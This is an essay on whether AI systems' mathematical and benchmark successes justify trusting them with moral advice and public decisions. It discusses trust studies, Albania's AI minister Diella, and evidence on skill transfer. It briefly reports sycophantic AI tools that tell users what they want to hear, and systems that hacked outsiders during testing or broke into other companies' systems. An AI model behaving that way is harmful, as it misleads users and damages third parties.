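In four studies with 2,604 people, published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever does the most good overall even if it harms someone, and they expected AI to give such advice. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human.

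Another study from 2025 seems to contradict this. Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o answer dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

The difference probably arises because Myers and Everett told people that the adviser was an AI, whereas Dillion's participants judged the text without being told who had written it. A halo from AI's reputation could have influenced the Dillion ratings only where participants guessed the source. Those ratings also don't establish that the advice was better, because readers may prefer advice that is longer, kinder or closer to what they already think, and there was no set of correct answers to compare the ratings with.

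People may follow moral advice even when they know it comes from an AI. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had given advice on both sides, and participants' judgments moved towards whichever side they read, even if they knew that a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Similarly, the students who watched the Belgian lecturer denied that liking him had affected their ratings.

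Everett and colleagues describe a similar split in a later study across several cultures. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments about as much after advice from either. Other experiments found that AI moral advice could persuade people without giving good reasons, and that some people found selfish advice more persuasive than altruistic advice.

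People relied on the advice without trusting it much, so surveys of trust probably understate how far AI can influence moral judgments. However, the dilemmas were mostly hypothetical, so people could change their minds without consequences. The daughter deciding about her father has more reason to resist advice from a source she distrusts, though she may also be more desperate for someone to settle the matter.

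### Competence and good intentions

Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in performance, the belief that a system works accurately and reliably, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People can have one without the other. The researchers cite a study of 20 AI systems in which both beliefs predicted overall trust, but performance was the better predictor for Google Maps and morality for autonomous killer drones. Although autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, people strongly disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see them as less moral.

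To detect a halo effect of a system's performance on moral trust, researchers would have to change the performance and see whether people's moral trust changed with it. Many studies can't do this because of how they measure trust. One widely used questionnaire averages ratings of "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. A user who rates reliability 7 and integrity 3 has the same average as one who rates both 5, although only the second might ask the system for moral advice.

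Some evidence suggests that agreement can create a halo. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people saw sycophantic AI tools, which tell users what they want to hear, as more intelligent and more moral. Agreeing with someone is poor evidence of either quality. Similarly, in the experiment with coloured shapes, participants overrated the skill of sources who shared their politics.

Everett and colleagues see no guarantee that a more intelligent AI will be more moral, so under the correlation benchmark, an AI's technical success may justify little extra trust in its moral advice. Some extra trust is still reasonable, because good moral advice requires judging consequences accurately, and a capable system is more likely to do that. But capability makes a system with bad aims more dangerous, because it will be better at persuading people.

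### Assuming that an AI shares one's values

People may trust an AI with a question of value simply because they think it shares their preferences. A study by He and colleagues found that people projected their own preferences onto AI in choices with no single correct answer for everyone, such as how much risk to take. Participants with more experience of AI projected about as much as the others and were no better at predicting its choices.

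When the researchers repeated the experiment with predictions about other people, participants projected their own preferences to a similar degree. But those predictions were substantially more accurate, because other people's choices were closer to the participants' own.

He and colleagues distinguish two mistakes. In anthropomorphic projection, people expect an AI to choose more like the average person than it does. In self-projection, they expect it to share their own particular preferences. The researchers then work out when someone who makes these mistakes will hand a decision to an AI. If the AI's departures from the average person's choice cancel out across decisions, their formula simplifies to

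expected loss from handing over = r² × B + (1 − ρ)² × D²

actual loss from handing over = B + D²

Here B is the average squared gap between the AI's choices and the choices the average person would want, and D is how far the user's preferences are from the average. The user's beliefs are correct when r is 1 and ρ is 0. A lower r means more anthropomorphic projection, and a higher ρ means more self-projection.

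Suppose that deciding for oneself always results in a loss of 3, counting both effort and mistakes. The first two rows of the table are for an average user (D = 0) with r = 0.5. The last two are for users with ρ = 0.5 and an AI that always makes the average person's choice (B = 0).

| User and AI | Expected loss from handing over | Actual loss from handing over | What the user does | Loss the user suffers |
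|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user, poorly aligned AI (B = 16) | 4 | 16 | Decides alone | 3 |
| Average user, better-aligned AI (B = 9) | 2.25 | 9 | Hands over | 9 |
| Slightly unusual user (D = 2) | 1 | 4 | Hands over | 4 |
| Very unusual user (D = 4) | 4 | 16 | Decides alone | 3 |

The average user is worse off with the better AI because it seems good enough to use. The very unusual user does better than the slightly unusual one because the gap is too large to overlook, even with self-projection. These results come from a model, and the experiment measured people's predictions, not whether they handed over real decisions.

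Projection of this kind isn't a halo effect, because the daughter may think the assistant values her father's independence as much as she does even if it has never impressed her. Researchers who found high trust in AI on moral questions would need to ask people what they expected the AI to choose before attributing that trust to its success in other domains.

### From exam scores to public office

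Green (2025), in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks*, describes the argument that AI can replace government workers because it matches or beats people on tests such as the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Green attributes this view particularly to the leaders of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in the early months of Donald Trump's second term.

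Green replied that a good exam score doesn't show that a system can do the job, which is also the objection to judging chatbots by medical exams. He also argued that AI couldn't handle the security rules and complex existing code that government programmers deal with. That example is less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but at the time an exam score was still poor evidence that AI could do such work.

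Better tests that measure real work could answer much of Green's objection, but they could not determine which goals an official should pursue. Green cites a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helped social workers decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. It predicted children's safety over two years, but the social workers prioritized immediate safety and often ignored the tool. More accurate predictions would not have resolved that disagreement.

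A program's predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one goal over another, even when the right decision depends on the goal. In a simplified housing case, a perfectly accurate program predicts a 60% chance that a man living alone will lose his home and a 40% chance that a family of four will lose theirs. A council with one flat to offer should choose the man if it wants to help the household most at risk. It should choose the family if it wants to keep as many people as possible housed, because helping the family prevents an expected 1.6 people from becoming homeless, compared with 0.6 for the man.

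The exam argument may also have had little to do with why DOGE wanted to use AI, since a government that wants fewer staff can cite an exam score without being impressed by it. Musk had promised to cut a trillion dollars of spending, and Green thinks talk of efficiency gave cover for austerity.

### What experiments have measured

No study appears to have shown people that an AI system excels at technical work such as mathematics or programming and then measured how much political authority they would give it, though two experiments come fairly close.

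Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had about 1,200 people in the UK read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions covered how officials do the work now, and others described AI doing it and emphasized the benefits. Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also increased the feeling of having lost control, from 4.14 to about 4.5 out of 7, and the share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45% to 23%.

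Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the beneficial system had largely satisfied people's demand for AI. The sense of lost control may instead have put some of them off. The rise in trust is also hard to attribute to AI, because the description of human officials included no promise of better service. Other participants read about the same benefits and a risk, such as the government becoming unable to work without AI. Between 66% and 71% of them wanted less AI, depending on the risk.

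The benefits in this experiment were in the same area of government, so the results provide little evidence about trust transfer. They do suggest that people can think better of a government for using AI well and still not want to give AI more power.

In the other experiment, in 2023, researchers hired about 1,500 Americans on an online labour market. Either an algorithm or a person assigned each worker to a better-paid or worse-paid task. Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. But several days later, their support for using algorithms in public decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps, did not differ from that of the other workers, whichever task they had been given.

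Reading expert comments about AI had more effect. Some workers rated such comments, most of them favourable, while others rated comments about fashion. The favourable comments about AI made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, but had little effect on their views about using it in parole decisions. Workers most often named a comment about AI's accuracy as the most persuasive. General praise for AI can therefore increase support for letting AI make some public decisions. But some of the comments were about how well AI makes judgments, which is directly relevant to those decisions, and no worker saw an AI system do anything impressive.

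A direct test would show one group a system solving a very hard mathematical problem and another group the same system doing a routine task. Both groups would then say whether the system should advise on a housing policy, decide unless an official overrules it, or decide alone.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system a political title. In January 2025, it launched Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement. According to the Tirana Times, he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" because Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

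This argument depends much more on moral trust than on technical skill. Rama claimed that a machine has no motive to cheat, not that a system good at finding forms must also be good at judging bids for a motorway. He is right that software has no use for bribes, but the people who choose its data, write its instructions and decide whether to follow its recommendations can still take them. The chatbot's earlier work may have made the appointment seem more plausible, but there is no evidence that it was the reason.

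Critics also questioned whether an AI could hold the office. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told the German broadcaster DW that Albania's constitution ties the role of minister to a physical person accountable to citizens. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar's reply, in a speech to parliament, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The president's decree had made Rama responsible for Diella. DW also found that the government had given no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision, so outsiders could not check whether anyone had validated it for procurement.

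The agency that developed Diella soon came under investigation. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). The investigation was still under way when Diella completed its first year in September 2026 (ABC Color, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*, 2026). These allegations concern officials and are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but they show why using a machine that can't be tempted by money is not enough to guarantee honest tenders.

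The actor Anila Bisha has also sued the government over the avatar, saying that officials used her face and voice for it without her consent (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

Diella still seems to have much less authority than its title suggests. In a 2026 speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would gather information about each business from more than 40 public registers, and it was "being prepared" to help with every stage, from technical specifications to bid evaluation. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions.

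If the government keeps to this, Diella will be an adviser, but if officials approve whatever it recommends, it would still have most of the authority that Rama first announced. The register searches are also easier to check than the bid evaluations. A business can see whether its tax records are correct, but a losing bidder may not be able to tell whether the system judged its proposal fairly.

Albania plans to introduce 83 AI assistants by the end of 2026, each serving one member of parliament, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The assistants are meant to transcribe sessions, summarize what a member has missed, and suggest strategic responses in debates. A member can check a transcript against a recording. If the transcripts are always right, the member may start to trust the political suggestions too, even though accurate transcripts are almost no evidence that the suggestions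 are good.

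## Mathematical results as evidence of wider ability

Few people would credit a machine with political wisdom for transcribing speeches accurately, but it is more tempting to do so when the machine proves famous theorems. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the proof, made with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's systems proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. OpenAI's systems also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim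 hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, and people tend to treat success at something humans find hard as a sign of high general ability. Companies have some interest in encouraging this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced an earlier model, lists science and professional work among the areas where the model leads, then gives its score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The announcement doesn't argue that the score supports the claims about other areas, but a reader could easily take it that way.

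### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026, before the autumn's proofs, a working group of 16 mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Most of it is about credit, publication and mathematicians' independence from technology companies, but two passages concern what mathematical success implies about other abilities.

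In one passage, the group complains that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before mathematicians have had time to evaluate them. It says this misleads the public by using "specific mathematical tasks as metrics for the general reasoning capacities of commercial products". The other passage explains that mathematics is so useful to AI companies because software can check a formal proof without human help, which gives developers almost unlimited feedback for training their models. The group adds that this strategy often rests on a "further assumption" that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general. The Next Web reports that the Declaration treats this assumption sceptically, though the text only calls it an assumption.

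The group also warned that automated techniques can produce plausible but wrong mathematical arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. That warning was about the technology of May 2026, and it has little force against the main results of the autumn, which came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. The separate objection about general reasoning made no prediction about mathematics, so theorems cannot refute it, and testing it requires evidence from other fields.

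### The case that mathematics improves reasoning generally

People who expect wider benefits see mathematics as the foundational language of science. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes their view that machines that reason precisely about mathematics are central to automating scientific discovery. A hard proof requires breaking a problem into parts, keeping a long argument consistent, and going back when a step fails. A system that learned to do this in mathematics, where mistakes are easy to catch, might also do it when diagnosing an illness or looking for a flaw in a contract.

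If that is right, models that are good at mathematics should usually be good at other things too. Training a model on mathematics alone should also improve its other work.

### Correlations between models

A strong result in mathematics is a good reason to expect more of a model on other tests, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The average correlations given at the start were .56 and .73, though college mathematics was less closely tied to general ability. At those correlations, a model 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics should be about 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations above average on another test.

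But a correlation across many models is a poor guide to one exceptional model. Among children aged 5 to 16, height correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children are taller and know more words. Yet a tall eight-year-old probably knows no more words than a short one. Similarly, newer and larger models do better at nearly everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. If a developer gives one model a lot of extra training in mathematics, its mathematics score may rise without any effect on its other abilities.

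The correlation also shrinks when the models are close to one another in ability. Suppose it is r across all models, and mathematical ability among the leading ones varies only u times as much as it does across all of them. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leading models is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = .73 and u = 0.3, this comes to about .31. A hospital choosing between this year's leading models would therefore learn much less from their mathematics scores than a correlation of .73 suggests.

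Most benchmarks also have an answer key. A high correlation between benchmark scores shows that models good at one kind of question with a known answer are usually good at another. It is much weaker evidence about questions without a known answer, such as whether to move a father into a care home.

It is also hard to describe a model's behaviour with one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. The benchmarks overlapped a good deal, but explaining most of the differences between models took three factors: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they deal with harm that depends on context. If safety alone takes three numbers to describe, a mathematics score is unlikely to stand in for all of them.

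### Training a model on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues tested the causal claim. They first examined more than 20 publicly available models that had improved at mathematics, and found that most had not carried the improvement over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, did better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions.

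These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers trained one small model, Qwen3-14B, by each method on the same mathematics problems. The table shows its percentage scores. They trained two versions by imitation, and the table includes the one that was better at mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
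| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test, including those that involve little reasoning, such as following instructions. This is the best evidence here that mathematics trains more general abilities. Imitation made the model nearly as good at mathematics but worse at programming, medical questions and ordinary conversation. Two models with similar mathematics scores can therefore differ a lot on other tasks, and a user who sees only the mathematics can't tell whether their model has also improved at those tasks.

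Gains in mathematics transfer less to other tests than the researchers' summary suggests. They measure transfer by dividing a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain in mathematics and multiplying by 100, so a score of 100 means the two gains were equal. For reinforcement learning, they report about 80 on the other reasoning tests. The planning score dominates that average because it started so low that its rise counts as a gain of over 500%. Without planning, the same formula gives about 15.

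Some of the gain in planning may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning, because the model had not previously been trained to answer questions. The medical score is more relevant to the traveller with the malaria tablets, and it rose by less than 3 points, while the mathematics score rose by 26.

Huan and colleagues also examined why the two methods differed. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and its choice of words less than imitation did. The words it changed were often logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthened the model's reasoning without changing its other knowledge, although a shift in vocabulary can't prove it.

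The experiment used one small model from 2025. The largest developers train on many subjects at once, so when one of their models improves at both mathematics and medicine, outsiders can't tell whether the mathematics training contributed to the improvement in medicine.

### Proteins and cryptography

Recent work in biology and cryptography shows that general-purpose models can do expert work outside pure mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how its models used reasoning and code to design new proteins meant to bind to five chosen targets, a job that usually requires specialized biology models. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and about 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

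That is evidence that these models can do more than mathematics. But they had also learned from a great deal of writing about biology, and OpenAI had no version trained without mathematics to compare them with. The result is therefore better evidence of broad ability than of transfer from one field to another.

An 11% success rate is also useful only because a laboratory can test the designs. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that does. The traveller can't test 20 malaria tablets in the same way.

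Cryptography is much closer to mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect messages even from quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack. Lean has checked the proofs. The work is impressive, but it is little evidence of the model's ability in fields further from mathematics.

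People kept the authority to decide how to respond to the new knowledge in Claude's results. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the current US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. The US standards agency then made its own assessment.

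AI models have not improved at the same pace in every field. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but reports mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump. Earlier models were already strong, so some of the tests may have left little room for improvement.

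### Judging which research is worth doing

Models have done worse at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5.

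The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would do so in 77%. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models scored near 50%.

Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported that two of them scored near chance and one below it. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Someone who used that score to judge whether the new model could choose a research programme would have been badly misled.

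However, TASTE doesn't prove that models lack judgment. It measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed. The experts' estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%, so a score of 60% should be compared with a figure closer to 80% than 100%.

Fable 5's mistakes may also come partly from giving too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do this when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which would be unlikely if it were guessing. Developers might be able to correct this weighting fairly easily.

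Other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing problems than at working on them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and had them decide which experiments to run, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing, although the margin of error runs from a small advantage to a fourfold one.

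TasteVal has only a few experts per problem, so its human baseline might have been higher with more attempts. It still shows that a model can do better than people at something researchers usually call taste. By its main measure, the leading models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so findings about what models can't judge may soon be out of date.

### Checkable answers as a dividing line

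In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where software can easily verify success and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But when they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, including two that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains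 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The most likely explanation is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether an answer is right. A proof checker or a software test gives that signal in seconds, so a model can practise millions of times. For a choice between two research programmes, the signal may take years to arrive, and people may still disagree about it. A model gets much less practice at such tasks, and what it learns from them may be less reliable.

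Checking also hides failures. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in only 1 of every 100 attempts. If its developers run 500 attempts and let the checker discard the bad ones, they have a 99% chance of getting at least one correct proof, and the public sees only what passes. A system with the same success rate at medical advice would be useless to someone who asks once and has no checker. The published proofs are still correct, but the traveller can't learn from them how often the system is wrong.

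Nobody needs to trust the system to accept such a proof, because Lean would accept the same proof from a stranger or a notoriously unreliable program. Mathematics is therefore an odd place for an AI system to earn trust, since trust matters less there than almost anywhere else. The daughter deciding about her father's care has no such checker for the assistant's advice, so she has to depend on the assistant in a way that a mathematician doesn't.

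This dividing line has exceptions. Political scientists have no program that can verify a good study design, yet Hall and Myers found that models did well at designing studies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that are even harder to explain by ease of checking alone. From August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Code is usually easier to check than a judgment that something looks wrong, so one might have expected the opposite order.

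Serving code may be harder, since it has to be fast as well as correct. Researchers may also have given agents easier monitoring jobs and harder programming ones. In October, agents overall completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March, but OpenAI says researchers may have changed what they assigned.

OpenAI calls this unevenness a jagged frontier. Jaggedness means that an AI system is much better at one task than at another, even though people expect skill at the first to come with skill at the second. For example, the same kind of engineer monitors training runs and writes serving code. A manager who has seen an agent do one well might reasonably assign it the other, but by OpenAI's figures the agent would fail at that task three times out of four.

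Checkability is therefore a useful first guide to where mathematical success will carry over, but it can't replace testing the system on the job itself. It also helps predict where misplaced trust would last longest. The manager will soon discover that the code doesn't work, but a research funder who lets a model choose between proposals may never find out what the rejected ones would have achieved.

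### Trust after the proofs

At least one former official has drawn a cautious lesson from AI's mathematical results. Taylor (2026), who runs an AI company and earlier set up the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* in August, after OpenAI had produced new mathematical results with checkable proofs. He discussed these results alongside reports that systems from three companies had hacked outsiders during testing, and argued that the government should require public, standardized safety tests. He valued the proofs because others could check them, and he wanted more such checking in other areas.

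The Leiden group likewise urged policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. This is good advice for assessing the mathematics, but a mathematician who can explain why a proof is deep may not know whether the same system can judge bids for a motorway. Officials would also need advice from people who understand procurement.

Both are arguments about how officials should respond, and neither measures whether the proofs have changed how far the public or officials trust AI in other fields. KFF conducted its polls on AI and health before the autumn's results, so repeating their questions would show whether trust has risen since. It wouldn't show why, because during the same months there was news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and more people had tried AI for themselves. Telling a random half of the respondents about the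 Riemann proof before asking the questions would help separate its effect from these other influences.

Documents may reveal more than polls about officials' trust in AI systems. A tender or ministry memo that cited a mathematical result as a reason to let a system decide benefit claims would be direct evidence of trust transfer. If the same file contained no tests on benefit claims, it would also show that officials had accepted the mathematical result in place of validation.
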